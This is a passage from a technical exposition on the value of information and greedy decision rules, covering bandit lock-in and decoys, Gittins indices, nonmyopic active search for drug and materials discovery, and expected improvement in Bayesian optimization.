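Suppose a decision-maker has 100 alternatives, whose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a budget of 100 measurements, each with an error whose standard deviation is 10. If they measure every alternative once and choose the one with the best result, the chosen alternative has a true value of 0.25 on average. Measuring only five alternatives 20 times each raises this to 0.47, even though the other 95 probably include many better ones. This is because 20 measurements can partly separate good alternatives from bad ones, while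 a single measurement this noisy gives almost no information.

Frazier and Powell also showed that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each alternative has enough measurements. The problem for one-step rules therefore arises at the start, when the decision-maker knows least.

### Why a little information can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this result in 1984. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, so any useful information must have increasing returns over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the conditions and extend the theorem. The main requirements are that test results become informative gradually as the test's quality rises from zero, and that the best decision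 also changes gradually.

The mechanic's problem shows the effect when the amount of information is measured by the accuracy of a single test. With a prior of 0.7, a test is worth nothing until its accuracy passes 70 per cent, and then its value rises by 0.01 for each extra percentage point. With a prior of 0.5, the mechanic is indifferent between the parts, and any accuracy above 50 per cent has value. Such a tie is one way the theorem's conditions can fail because, as Chade and Schlee point out, even a tiny change in belief can then alter the best choice.

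Buyers therefore do not purchase information in small amounts, and their demand jumps as the price changes. The mechanic buys no tests if each costs more than about 0.0178, but just below that price the best rule uses 4.3 tests on average.

Chade and Schlee consider their conditions for the theorem strong, but they conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a general model. They also give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before, no matter how many the decision-maker already has.

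### Measuring the amount of information differently

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far results move the decision-maker's beliefs on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy, rather than by the number of tests or their accuracy. The decision-maker can choose any experiment that provides a given amount. The value of information is then always concave, so each additional unit is worth no more than the one before, and even a small amount has a positive value.

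The proof uses the fact that a decision-maker can choose between two experiments at random. Running each half the time gives the average of their amounts of information and the average of their values. The best experiment with that average amount of information must be worth at least as much, which is what concavity requires.

In the mechanic's case, one 60 per cent test lowers the entropy of the belief by 0.017 on average and is worth nothing. A lottery that reveals the faulty part 2.8 per cent of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, lowers the entropy by the same average amount. The lottery is worth about 0.008 (0.028 × 0.3), because the mechanic gains 0.3 on average from knowing which part is faulty.

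Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, where the decision-maker gets the least useful experiment that provides a given amount of information. Small amounts are then worthless for almost every prior, as in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. The shape of the curve therefore depends on which experiments are available. A mechanic who can only repeat a 60 per cent test cannot choose the lottery, so the first two tests are still worth nothing.

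Rewarding the mechanic for each fall in entropy would make a one-step rule start testing, much as the information bonus did for the rover in RockSample. But it would not restore the 63 per cent guarantee, because these gains can also rise from one test to the next. After one result pointing to the valve, the mechanic is less sure than before, and the next test lowers entropy by 0.019 on average instead of 0.017.

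## Multi-armed bandits: greedy choice with unknown rewards

In a multi-armed bandit, the same action provides both information and reward, unlike in the mechanic's problem. A player repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, or arms, each of which pays a random reward with a fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and sees only the rewards of the arms they pull. Unlike the channels in a restless bandit, an arm stays the same while the player pulls others. A doctor choosing between new drugs for a series of patients faces a similar problem, as does a website choosing which advertisement to show.

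Exploitation means pulling the arm that has done best so far, and exploration means pulling another arm to learn more about it. A greedy player only exploits. In the usual version, the player pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far.

Researchers measure performance by regret, which is how much less the player earns on average than someone who knew the best arm from the start. If μₖ is the average reward of arm k and μ* is the highest average, then

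regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μₖ) × expected number of pulls of arm k, summed over all arms

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, whereas linear growth means the player keeps losing a fixed amount per round on average.

### Getting stuck on the worse arm

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5, and each gives 0 otherwise. The greedy player tries each arm once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A gives 0 and B gives 1. A's average is then 0, and B's average can never fall to 0 because it includes a success. The player therefore pulls B forever, which is called lock-in. B's expected reward is 0.2 lower than A's, so this outcome alone lowers the player's expected reward by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round.

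The full loss is larger because the player can also lock in to B when both arms fail at first. If the player breaks ties at random, B is then the first to give a reward with probability 5/12, after which the player never returns to A. This raises the probability of lock-in to at least 0.21 and the loss to at least 0.04 per round.

Over 10,000 rounds, the greedy player loses at least 400. A player who pulls each arm 100 times and then sticks with the one that did better loses less than 25. Most of that loss comes from pulling B 100 times, because the chance of then choosing the wrong arm is only about 0.2 per cent.

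Starting with a less extreme estimate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the player initially considers all success rates equally likely. After one failure, the estimate for A is 1/3 instead of 0, and after one success, the estimate for B is 2/3. B's estimate then stays above 1/3 forever with probability 0.76, so the greedy player still gets stuck with probability at least 0.11.

Lock-in is less likely when the arms are very different. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, where there is only a 0.01 probability that the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds at the start. Regret still grows linearly, because the loss in those rare cases never ends.

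### Decoys

The player in this example knows nothing about how the arms are related. Often, though, the result of one arm gives some information about others, as when a shop tests similar prices. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when greedy choice succeeds in such problems.

In the main setting, the player has a finite list of reward functions, one of which is true. Each function gives an average reward for every arm. Observed rewards include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After some warm-up pulls, the greedy player uses least squares to find the function that best fits the results so far, then pulls the best arm under that function. The following list has three functions for two arms.

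| Reward function | Arm A | Arm B | Best arm | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.7 | 0.5 | A | f₂ |
| f₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | B | None |
| f₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | None |

Suppose f₁ is true and the player keeps pulling B. The average reward from B settles at 0.5. B also has an average reward of 0.5 under f₂, where it is the best arm, so the player finds no reason to stop, however many times they pull it. Slivkins and colleagues call f₂ a decoy for f₁. In general, a decoy is a function whose best arm is not the best under the true function but has the same average reward under both.

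Now suppose f₃ is true. If the player keeps pulling B, B's average reward settles at 0.4. Only f₃ gives B that value, and under f₃ A is better. B is then self-identifiable, meaning that its average reward is enough to show that it isn't the best arm. A problem is self-identifiable if every arm except the best is self-identifiable, or equivalently, if it has no decoy.

In the earlier example, the player knew nothing about how the arms were related, so any function that keeps B's average at 0.5 and puts A's below 0.5 would be a decoy for f₁. If the player knew that the two averages added up to 1.2, f₁ would have no decoys, because learning that B's average is 0.5 would reveal that A's is 0.7.

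### When greedy choice succeeds

Let K be the number of arms and T₀ the number of warm-up pulls. Let Γ be the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true function and any other function on the list. If f₁ is the true function, Γ is 0.1. Slivkins and colleagues proved two results.

- If there is no decoy, expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t), whatever the warm-up data. The notation O(log t) means at most a constant multiple of log t.
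- If there is a decoy and the player starts with one pull of each arm, there is a fixed probability p > 0 that the player pulls the decoy's best arm in every later round. Expected regret then grows by at least p times the difference between the best arm and that arm in every round.

The proof of the first result computes an error for each function. For each arm, it multiplies the number of pulls by the squared difference between the observed average and the function's value, then sums over the arms. The true function's error stays small because each arm's average approaches its true value as pulls accumulate. If a function has the wrong value for an arm that isn't the best, then after many pulls of that arm, the function's value differs from the observed average by at least Γ/2, so the function's error grows with every further pull.

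After an inferior arm has been pulled a number of times roughly proportional to K/Γ², ignoring logarithmic factors, the best-fitting function must have the correct value for that arm. Because the arm is self-identifiable, it isn't the best arm under that function, so the player stops pulling it. The same reasoning limits the pulls of every other inferior arm.

The second proof combines two events. In the first, the warm-up result for every arm except the decoy's best arm is close to the decoy's value for that arm. In the second, the average for the decoy's best arm stays close to the arm's true value forever. If both happen, the decoy remains the best fit, so the player keeps pulling its best arm and learns nothing more about the others. The events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is positive.

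In the simplest case, the list contains only f₁ and f₂, and f₁ is true. The functions differ only on A, so f₂ fits better whenever A's observed average is below 0.5. If A's true average is 0.7 and the noise is 1, its first result is below 0.5 with probability 0.42. The player then switches to B, whose results cannot favour f₁ over f₂. The probability of lock-in is therefore at least 0.42, and lock-in reduces the average reward by at least 0.08 per round.

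### What the theorem leaves open

Slivkins and colleagues point out that the probability of lock-in can be very small. Their guaranteed minimum falls exponentially as K/Γ² grows, and K/Γ² is 200 for the list of three functions. The true probability can be much higher, as the 42 per cent shows, and it depends on the warm-up data. With 100 warm-up pulls of each arm instead of one, the chance that A's average starts below 0.5 falls from 42 to 2.3 per cent. With 1,000, it is about one in ten billion. "Failure" in the theorem means linear regret for some starting data, and a player with plenty of data may never experience it.

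Logarithmic regret can also be large in practice, because (K/Γ)² is 400 for the same list, before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that, when there is no decoy, regret grows more slowly than t for any method that stops pulling an arm once the data show, with high confidence, both its average reward and that another arm is better. Greedy choice therefore succeeds for every starting point only in problems that are easy for any reasonable method.

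Such problems are uncommon among standard bandits. The paper finds decoys in almost all cases where rewards are linear or polynomial functions of the arm, or where the player knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. For example, suppose a shop's average profit at price x is 0.8 − (x − 0.5)², so the best price is 0.5. At a price of 0.4, profit is 0.79. The curve 0.79 − (x − 0.4)² gives the same profit at that price but peaks there, so it is a decoy. A shop stuck at 0.4 loses only 0.01 per round, but a similar decoy exists at 0.2, where a stuck shop loses 0.09 per round.

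Slivkins and colleagues also extended the result to infinite lists of functions, although some cases between success and failure remain unresolved.

### Many arms that are nearly as good

Getting stuck on one arm matters less when many arms are good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T arms, where T is the number of rounds (about 141 arms for 20,000 rounds).

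An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 has exactly a one-half chance that its running average never falls to 0.8 or below. If there are 100 arms with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10 of them have success rates of at least 0.9. The chance that all 10 averages fall to 0.8 or below at some point is at most 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, at least one arm's average stays above 0.8 forever, and the greedy player eventually abandons any arm with a true success rate below 0.8 because its average falls below that arm's. The player may drop several excellent arms but is very likely to end up with a good one.

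A greedy player tries a new arm only because the current one has given low rewards, which Bayati and colleagues call free exploration. This is enough to discard bad arms quickly, while methods that explore deliberately keep sampling them to confirm that they are bad.

When there are very many arms, pulling each one even once loses a lot of reward. Jedor and colleagues tested 2,000 arms over 5,000 rounds. 64 arms had a success rate of 0.9, and the rest had rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Pulling every arm once loses about 1,160 in reward on average, out of a possible 4,500. They instead ran the greedy method on a random subset of about 390 arms, which contains about 12 of the best arms on average. Pulling each arm in the subset once loses only about 225. This method had lower regret than every other method they tested, including one that also used a subset of arms.

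Bayati and colleagues ran a wider comparison over 20,000 rounds. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to the average reward of arms that the player has rarely pulled, much like the formula that POMCP uses. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each arm from the player's beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest value. The table shows average regret as a multiple of the regret of greedy choice on a random subset of arms, when the arms' average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

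| Method | 1,000 arms, rewards 0 or 1 | 3,000 arms, rewards 0 or 1 | 1,000 arms, Gaussian rewards | 3,000 arms, Gaussian rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random subset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, random subset | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.55 |
| Greedy, all arms | 3.22 | 9.29 | 1.20 | 2.68 |
| Thompson sampling, all arms | 3.61 | 10.93 | 3.61 | 4.81 |
| UCB, random subset | 6.74 | 7.56 | 3.79 | 3.63 |
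| UCB, all arms | 17.47 | 26.85 | 6.74 | 7.51 |

Greedy choice on a subset of the arms had the lowest or joint lowest regret in 33 of the 36 settings that Bayati and colleagues tested. When rewards were Gaussian, Thompson sampling started from an incorrect prior for the arms, so the comparison is less fair to it.

These results are consistent with the theorem on decoys, which concerns a fixed set of arms and unlimited time. A player who settles on an arm with a mean reward of 0.95 when the best arm's is 0.99 still has linear regret, but loses only 0.04 per round on average. UCB eventually overtakes greedy choice, though Jedor and colleagues note that this can take an extremely large number of rounds. Bayati and colleagues proved that no method can have regret much below √T in this setting. With rewards of 0 or 1, greedy choice on a subset of about √T arms matches this bound up to logarithmic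 factors. Their guarantee for Gaussian rewards is weaker, at about T^(2/3).

### Patients who differ

Greedy choice can also produce exploration as a side effect when the best arm differs from person to person. In a contextual bandit, the player sees information about each new case, such as a patient's age and test results, before choosing an arm. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies the version where the average reward is a linear function of this information, with unknown coefficients for each arm.

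Suppose each patient has a single measurement x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the average benefit of drug i is βᵢx. The greedy doctor estimates β₁ and β₂ from past patients and gives drug 1 when x times the estimated difference β₁ − β₂ is positive. Half of patients therefore get drug 1, whatever the estimates are. If the doctor's estimate of β₁ is much too low, patients with negative x still get drug 1, and their results correct the estimate.

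Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. If X is the list of a patient's measurements, written as a vector, the condition is that for some λ₀ > 0 and every direction u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ, counting only patients with X·u ≥ 0] ≥ λ₀

In other words, if a straight boundary through the origin divides the patients into two groups, each group still varies in every direction. With two arms, a greedy rule divides patients along such a boundary, so both arms keep receiving varied data. In the example, λ₀ is 1/6.

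Bastani and colleagues proved that regret then grows logarithmically, which is the best possible rate. After t patients, the error in the estimates is about 1/√t. The doctor chooses the wrong drug only when the two drugs differ by less than about that much, which happens for a fraction of about 1/√t of patients. Each mistake reduces the reward by at most about 1/√t, so the expected loss on patient t is about 1/t, and the total loss over T patients grows like log T.

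The condition fails if one drug can be better for everyone by a constant amount. A few bad results could then lower the estimate for that drug so far that no patient receives it, and the doctor would never discover the mistake. The proof also requires exactly two arms. With three, one arm can look second best for every patient and get no more data.

Bastani and colleagues simulated choosing between two drugs based on three measurements per patient, and averaged the results over 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10,000 patients each. Greedy choice had the lowest regret when covariate diversity held. When they added a constant benefit for each drug, greedy choice's regret grew linearly with the number of patients.

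A method called Greedy-First starts greedily and switches to a method that explores if any arm isn't receiving sufficiently varied data. In tests, it never switched when covariate diversity held. Without covariate diversity, it switched in only 69 of 1,000 problems in one setting and 139 in another. It had the lowest regret in both of those settings, because the greedy method usually works even without covariate diversity but has high regret when it fails.

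Bastani and colleagues also tested these methods on four healthcare datasets. Greedy choice and Greedy-First performed best on two of them, which involved EEG recordings and eye movements. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, greedy choice got stuck and Greedy-First did best. The fourth task was to choose a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Greedy choice had the lowest regret even though it never gave any patient the high dose, because very few patients needed it and the test counted every mistake equally. It would have done badly if the test had given more weight to mistakes with patients who needed the high dose.

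Bietti, Agarwal and Langford ran a much larger test, but other papers describe its results differently. Bastani and colleagues report that greedy choice beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400 of the 524 datasets. Jedor and colleagues describe greedy choice as the second most efficient method in the test, very close to the first. Slivkins and colleagues describe the evidence from large experiments as mixed.

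The decoy theorem helps explain why variety among patients helps greedy choice. With linear rewards and sufficiently varied patients, the results of any treatment rule are enough to determine all the coefficients, so no decoy can exist, even with more than two arms. But Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common when the doctor knows only that similar patients respond similarly. Variety therefore helps most when results from some patients can predict the results for very different ones.

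### The Gittins index

The value of exploration can be calculated exactly for one important class of bandits, in which the player discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, the game has no end, and the result of one arm gives no information about another. Planning directly would mean tracking the player's beliefs about every arm at once. As *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) recounts, Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that the player can instead calculate one number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest number. The Whittle index extends this idea to restless bandits.

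The Gittins index is the highest discounted average reward that the player can get from an arm by choosing the best time to stop pulling it:

index = largest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of pulls until stopping)

Each arm therefore becomes a separate stopping problem. For a new arm whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the expected reward from a single pull is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, pulling the arm until its first failure gives an expected discounted reward of 1.73 and an expected discounted number of pulls of 2.56, a ratio of 0.677. The best rule also allows some failures after a run of successes, which raises the ratio to 0.703.

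*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) finds the best rule by charging the player a price λ for each pull. If the player's belief is equivalent to s successes in n pulls, the value of being able to continue is

V(s, n) = the larger of 0 and s/n − λ + γ[(s/n) V(s + 1, n + 1) + (1 − s/n) V(s, n + 1)]

The index is the price at which this value falls to 0. A new arm starts with s = 1 and n = 2. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the calculation has to stop at some large n.

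| Discount factor γ | Average reward of a new arm | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.559 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.703 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.870 |

The gap between the last two columns is the value of what the player might learn. It grows with γ because a player who discovers a good arm can use it for longer. It also depends on how uncertain the player is about an arm's average reward. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the index never falls as this uncertainty grows.

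Suppose the player can choose between this new arm and one known to pay 0.65 on average. The greedy player always pulls the known arm, for a total discounted reward of 6.5 at γ = 0.9. The known arm's index is 0.65, which is less than the new arm's 0.703, so the best policy is to try the new arm first. This raises the total to about 6.7.

A planner with limited look-ahead also finds this policy, but only if it looks far enough ahead. The first pull of the new arm earns 0.15 less on average than a pull of the known arm, and the player makes up the difference only over many later pulls, if the new arm turns out to be good. A planner that looks seven steps ahead still chooses the known arm, and at eight steps it narrowly favours the new one.

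The optimal policy for a player who discounts future rewards can also get stuck. If the new arm fails on its first pull, its index drops to about 0.50 and the player returns to the known arm for ever. If the new arm's true success rate is 0.9, this happens with probability 0.1, and the player then loses an average of 0.25 in every later round, so expected regret grows linearly. At γ = 0.9, all the rounds after the fiftieth carry only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so avoiding a permanent loss doesn't justify giving up reward now. A player who cares equally about every round has to explore more.

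## Searching for drugs and materials on a fixed budget

Unlike a bandit player, who can return to a good arm as often as they like, a chemist screening a library of compounds gains nothing from testing the same one twice. A success is therefore useful partly for what it suggests about similar compounds. The chemist can also test only a limited number of compounds, often a few hundred from a library of 100,000 or more. The goal may be to find as many active compounds as possible, or only the best one.

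### Active search

In active search, a searcher has a list of n items, a few of which are targets, such as compounds that bind to a particular protein. The searcher can test T items, one at a time, and learns after each test whether the item is a target. Each target found gives a reward of 1.

A statistical model gives p(x | D), the probability that item x is a target given the results D so far. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, use a model in which this probability depends on the results for the 50 or 100 items most similar to x. With ℓ tests left, the value of testing x next is

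V(x | D, ℓ) = p(x | D) + E[largest V(x′ | D and the result for x, ℓ − 1) over all untested items x′]

The first term is the probability of an immediate hit, and the second is the expected number of later hits. With one test left, the second term is zero, so the greedy choice, the item most likely to be a hit, is optimal.

An exact planner must consider n items with two possible results each at every step, so the computation for planning ℓ steps ahead grows as (2n)^ℓ. With 100,000 items, it must consider about 40 billion combinations to plan two steps ahead and 8 × 10¹⁵ to plan three. Planning all 500 tests of a typical search would involve about 10²⁶⁵⁰. Jiang and colleagues put the practical limit at about three steps, even for programs that skip most unpromising items.

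A short look-ahead also undervalues finding a new group of targets. Early in a 500-test search, such a find could lead to hundreds of later hits, but a two-step planner includes at most one in its estimate.

### ENS: treating the remaining tests as one batch

Jiang and colleagues proposed a policy called efficient nonmyopic search, or ENS, which considers the whole remaining budget. It assumes that after the next result, the searcher will choose all the other tests at once. The best batch is then easy to find, because it consists of the items with the highest probabilities. With ℓ tests left, ENS works as follows:

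1. For an item x, take the probability that x is a target.
2. Suppose that x is a target, update the model, and add up the ℓ − 1 highest probabilities among the other items. Then do the same supposing that x is not a target.
3. Average the two sums, weighted by the probability of each result, and add the probability from step 1.
4. Repeat this for every untested item, and test the one with the highest score.

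Suppose a chemist can test compounds from two families, each with more members than the chemist has tests. The chemist knows that 30 per cent of the compounds in the first family are active. The second family is untested, with a 5 per cent chance that all of its members are active and a 95 per cent chance that none are.

A greedy chemist always tests the known family, because 0.3 is more than 0.05. Under ENS, a compound from the known family scores 0.3ℓ. A compound from the untested family scores

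0.05 + (ℓ − 1) × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.05 + 0.335(ℓ − 1)

With 100 tests left, the untested family scores 33.2 and the greedy choice scores 30. The untested family still scores higher with nine tests left, 2.73 to 2.70, but lower with eight, 2.395 to 2.400. ENS therefore explores while enough tests remain to use a discovery, then switches to greedy choice, without the chemist having to set a parameter for how much to explore. A planner limited to looking eight steps ahead would never test the new family.

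The batch assumption makes the estimate too low, because a real searcher can react to every result. If there were 100 untested families like this one, a chemist following ENS would try them one by one until one proved active, finding about 81 active compounds on average. The initial ENS score is still only 33.2, but that is high enough to lead to the right choice.

The assumption does not affect the choice if, after the next result, further results would not change the probabilities of other items. ENS is also optimal when one or two tests are left. However, it assigns no value to a test that is useful only in combination with another, like the mechanic's weak tests, because one result alone does not change the best batch.

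Computing the scores for n candidates takes time proportional to about n² log n, and less with a model in which each result affects only a few similar candidates. Jiang and colleagues also found a way to rule out candidates that cannot have the highest score. On drug data, this eliminated about 93 per cent of candidates on average and cut the time for an experiment from about a day to about an hour.

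### What ENS gained in experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested ENS on 500 random points in a square. The targets were the points within a quarter of the square's width from its centre or from any corner, so about 98 lay around the centre and another 98 in the corners. Each search started from a known target near the centre and could test 200 points. Two-step look-ahead collected the central targets but rarely found those in the corners. ENS spent much of its first 100 tests around the edge of the central group and in some of the corners, leaving many likely targets for later. Over 100 trials, it found about 40 more targets on average than two-step look-ahead.

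The other experiments used real data. Each search started from a single random target, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over 20 starting points.

| Search | Tests | Greedy | Two-step | ENS | Gain of ENS over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from one conference among 39,788 computer science papers | 500 | 141 | 155 | 189 | 34% |
| Glass-forming alloys among 118,678 alloys | 900 | 798 | 802 | 815 | 2% |
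| Active compounds, first chemical description | 500 | 289 | 297 | 303 | 5% |
| Active compounds, second chemical description | 500 | 255 | 261 | 276 | 8% |

The targets in the alloy search were metallic glasses, which are tougher and more resistant to wear than ordinary crystalline alloys. They made up about 4 per cent of the alloys. With a budget of 900 tests, ENS had found fewer targets than the greedy policy after 100 tests (89.0 against 90.8) and after 300 (270 against 273), but it was ahead by test 500. With a budget of 100 tests, ENS explored less and found 94.5 targets.

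The drug results are averages over 120 searches, each for compounds with one kind of biological activity. Each library contained between 200 and 1,488 active compounds and the same 100,000 presumed inactive ones. Jiang and colleagues ran each search with two ways of describing a molecule as a list of chemical features. For comparison, they also trained the same model on a random 5 per cent of the library, about 5,000 compounds, and tested the 500 that it ranked highest. This found 189 active compounds with one description and 134 with the other, so even greedy choice benefited greatly from updating the model after each test.

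### Testing in batches

Laboratory machines can often screen 96 or more compounds at once, so the chemist has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) extended ENS to this case in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*. The score of a batch is its expected number of hits plus the expected sum of the highest hit probabilities among the remaining compounds once its results are known. There are too many possible batches to compare, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the compound that raises the score most. It estimates the score from a sample of possible results.

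On ten of the drug searches, with 500 tests each, the advantage of ENS over greedy choice grew with the batch size. When compounds were tested one at a time, ENS found 295 active compounds and greedy choice found 270, a gain of 9 per cent. In batches of 50, ENS found 281 against 240, and in batches of 100, 264 against 208, a gain of 27 per cent. A greedy batch contains the compounds most likely to be active, even if they are so similar that their results will mostly repeat each other, and the searcher cannot correct this until the batch is finished.

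In theory, batching can miss far more targets. Jiang and colleagues proved that for some problems the best one-at-a-time policy finds more targets than the best batch policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the batch size divided by log T.

### Larger libraries, cheaper tests and other searches

Computing time is still a problem for ENS on libraries of millions of molecules. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network to copy ENS's choices on artificial search problems. The network then worked on real problems of up to 6.7 million items, with only a minor loss in targets found.

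Chemists can also use computer simulations, which are cheaper than laboratory tests but less accurate. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) counts only targets that the laboratory confirms, so a simulation never gives an immediate reward and a greedy rule has no basis for choosing one. The paper's version of ENS values a simulation by how much its result could improve the remaining laboratory tests. It clearly beat the other policies tested on several scientific datasets.

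Active search has since spread to other settings. *Racing the Clock* (2026) studies a robot that has to find as many objects of a given kind as possible before it runs out of a budget such as time, distance or energy. The robot's policy takes the remaining budget as an input, because the same observations can call for different actions depending on how much budget is left. In the example above, the chemist tests the new family with nine tests left and the known one with eight, although the probabilities are the same. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes SCION, a system that searches in batches for materials or molecules with a hidden target property. Its tests return a measured value as well as a hit or a miss, so a near miss can also guide the next batch.

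### A hidden treasure that no efficient search can find

In theory, look-ahead can matter far more than it did in these experiments. Garnett and colleagues showed in 2012 that for any two look-ahead depths, there are active search problems in which the shallower planner does arbitrarily worse than the deeper one. Jiang and colleagues then proved that no polynomial-time policy, including ENS, can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal number of targets. Their theorem assumes that the policy can query the model for the probability that any item is a target, given any set of results, but cannot see how the model works inside.

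The proof encodes the location of a large group of targets in a small set of ordinary-looking items, as in Golovin and Krause's treasure hunting problems. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2023) gives a version whose size depends on a number m. With m = 8, it has about 4.3 billion items and 512 tests.

- The treasure is one of 65,536 clumps of 512 items. Every item in that clump is a target, and no item in the other clumps is.
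- All the other items are isolated, and each is a target with probability 0.29. Among them is a secret set of 256 items, which looks the same as the rest.
- The secret set gives the number of the treasure clump as 16 binary digits. Sixteen items, arranged in eight pairs, determine each digit. A pair counts as 1 if it contains at least one target, which has a probability of one half, and the digit is 1 if an odd number of pairs count as 1.

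Knowing seven of the eight pairs gives no information about the digit, because the last pair is equally likely to change it or leave it unchanged. Testing a few secret items therefore does not change the probability of any clump. To find the secret set, the searcher could use the model to calculate how each possible group of eight isolated items would affect the probability of a clump, but there are more than 10⁷² such groups.

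A searcher with unlimited computing power could do this before making any tests. It would then test the secret set, read the clump's number from the results and spend the other 256 tests there, finding about 331 targets in total. A greedy searcher would test isolated items throughout and find about 150. With m = 16, the greedy searcher would find about 1 per cent as many targets as the optimal one, and this fraction shrinks further as m grows.

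Nguyen and Garnett proved that the problem is just as hard when each additional target of the same kind is worth less, as it is when a chemist wants a variety of active compounds. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy choice doesn't apply, because the secret set sharply raises the expected gain from one clump.

Real libraries are unlikely to contain codes like this. Similar compounds tend to behave alike, so one hit leads a greedy searcher to others nearby. In the alloy search, 89 per cent of the greedy policy's tests were hits, so a perfect searcher could have found at most 102 more targets. ENS found 17 more. The search for conference papers left much more room for improvement, since only 28 per cent of the greedy policy's tests were hits. ENS only approximates full planning, which might achieve larger gains.

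All of these planners depend on the model's probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead might hurt if the model is wrong.

### Expected improvement: when only the best result counts

Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for problems such as finding one strong alloy when every experiment is expensive. Each setting x, such as a mixture of metals and a temperature, has an unknown value, and the reward is the highest value found by the end. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the value of each untested setting as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ is larger for settings far from any earlier experiment.

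The most common rule for choosing the next experiment is expected improvement. If b is the best result so far and y is the next result,

EI(x) = E[the larger of 0 and y − b] = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. If the immediate reward is the increase in the best result, the greedy choice is the candidate with the highest expected improvement.

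Suppose the best alloy so far has a strength of 70. A mixture with a predicted strength of 71 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of about 1.1. Another has a predicted strength of only 65, but with a standard deviation of 10 its expected improvement is about 2.0, so the rule selects it first. A greedy bandit player would choose the first mixture, because every poor reward counts against the total. Here a poor result wastes an experiment but does not lower the best strength already found, so even a greedy rule will test uncertain mixtures.

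The expected improvement rule ignores how much an experiment reveals about other settings. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, show how this wastes experiments. Predictions are most uncertain far from the existing data, and in a box-shaped space the most distant points are usually the corners, so the rule tends to pick one corner after another. Each result only improves predictions nearby, and in three dimensions only an eighth of the region around a corner lies inside the box. An experiment in the middle can reveal much more, even if its expected improvement is slightly lower.

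### Multi-step trees

Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, add the value of later experiments. With k experiments left, the value of trying x is

v(x | D, k) = EI(x | D) + E[largest v(x′ | D and the result for x, k − 1) over all settings x′]

The possible results and settings form a continuous range, so the program builds a tree from a sample of results. It considers ten possible results of the first experiment, five of the second for each of those, and three of the third for each of those. Every branch needs its own next setting, so a two-step tree contains 11 settings, a three-step tree 61, and a four-step tree 211. The obvious method optimises each setting separately and repeats this for every candidate first experiment. Jiang and colleagues instead optimise all the settings in the tree together, which is much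 faster and gives the same first experiment if the optimisation is exact.

They tested these trees on nine artificial functions that earlier researchers had chosen because they are hard to optimise. Each search started with a few random experiments and then ran 20 more for each dimension of the problem. They measured the gap between the best starting result and the true maximum, and scored each search by the share of that gap it closed, averaged over 100 runs per function.

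| Method | Share of the gap closed | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement (one step) | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four steps, with one predicted result per step | 0.761 | 17.5 |
| Twelve steps, with the last eleven as one batch | 0.763 | 15.6 |

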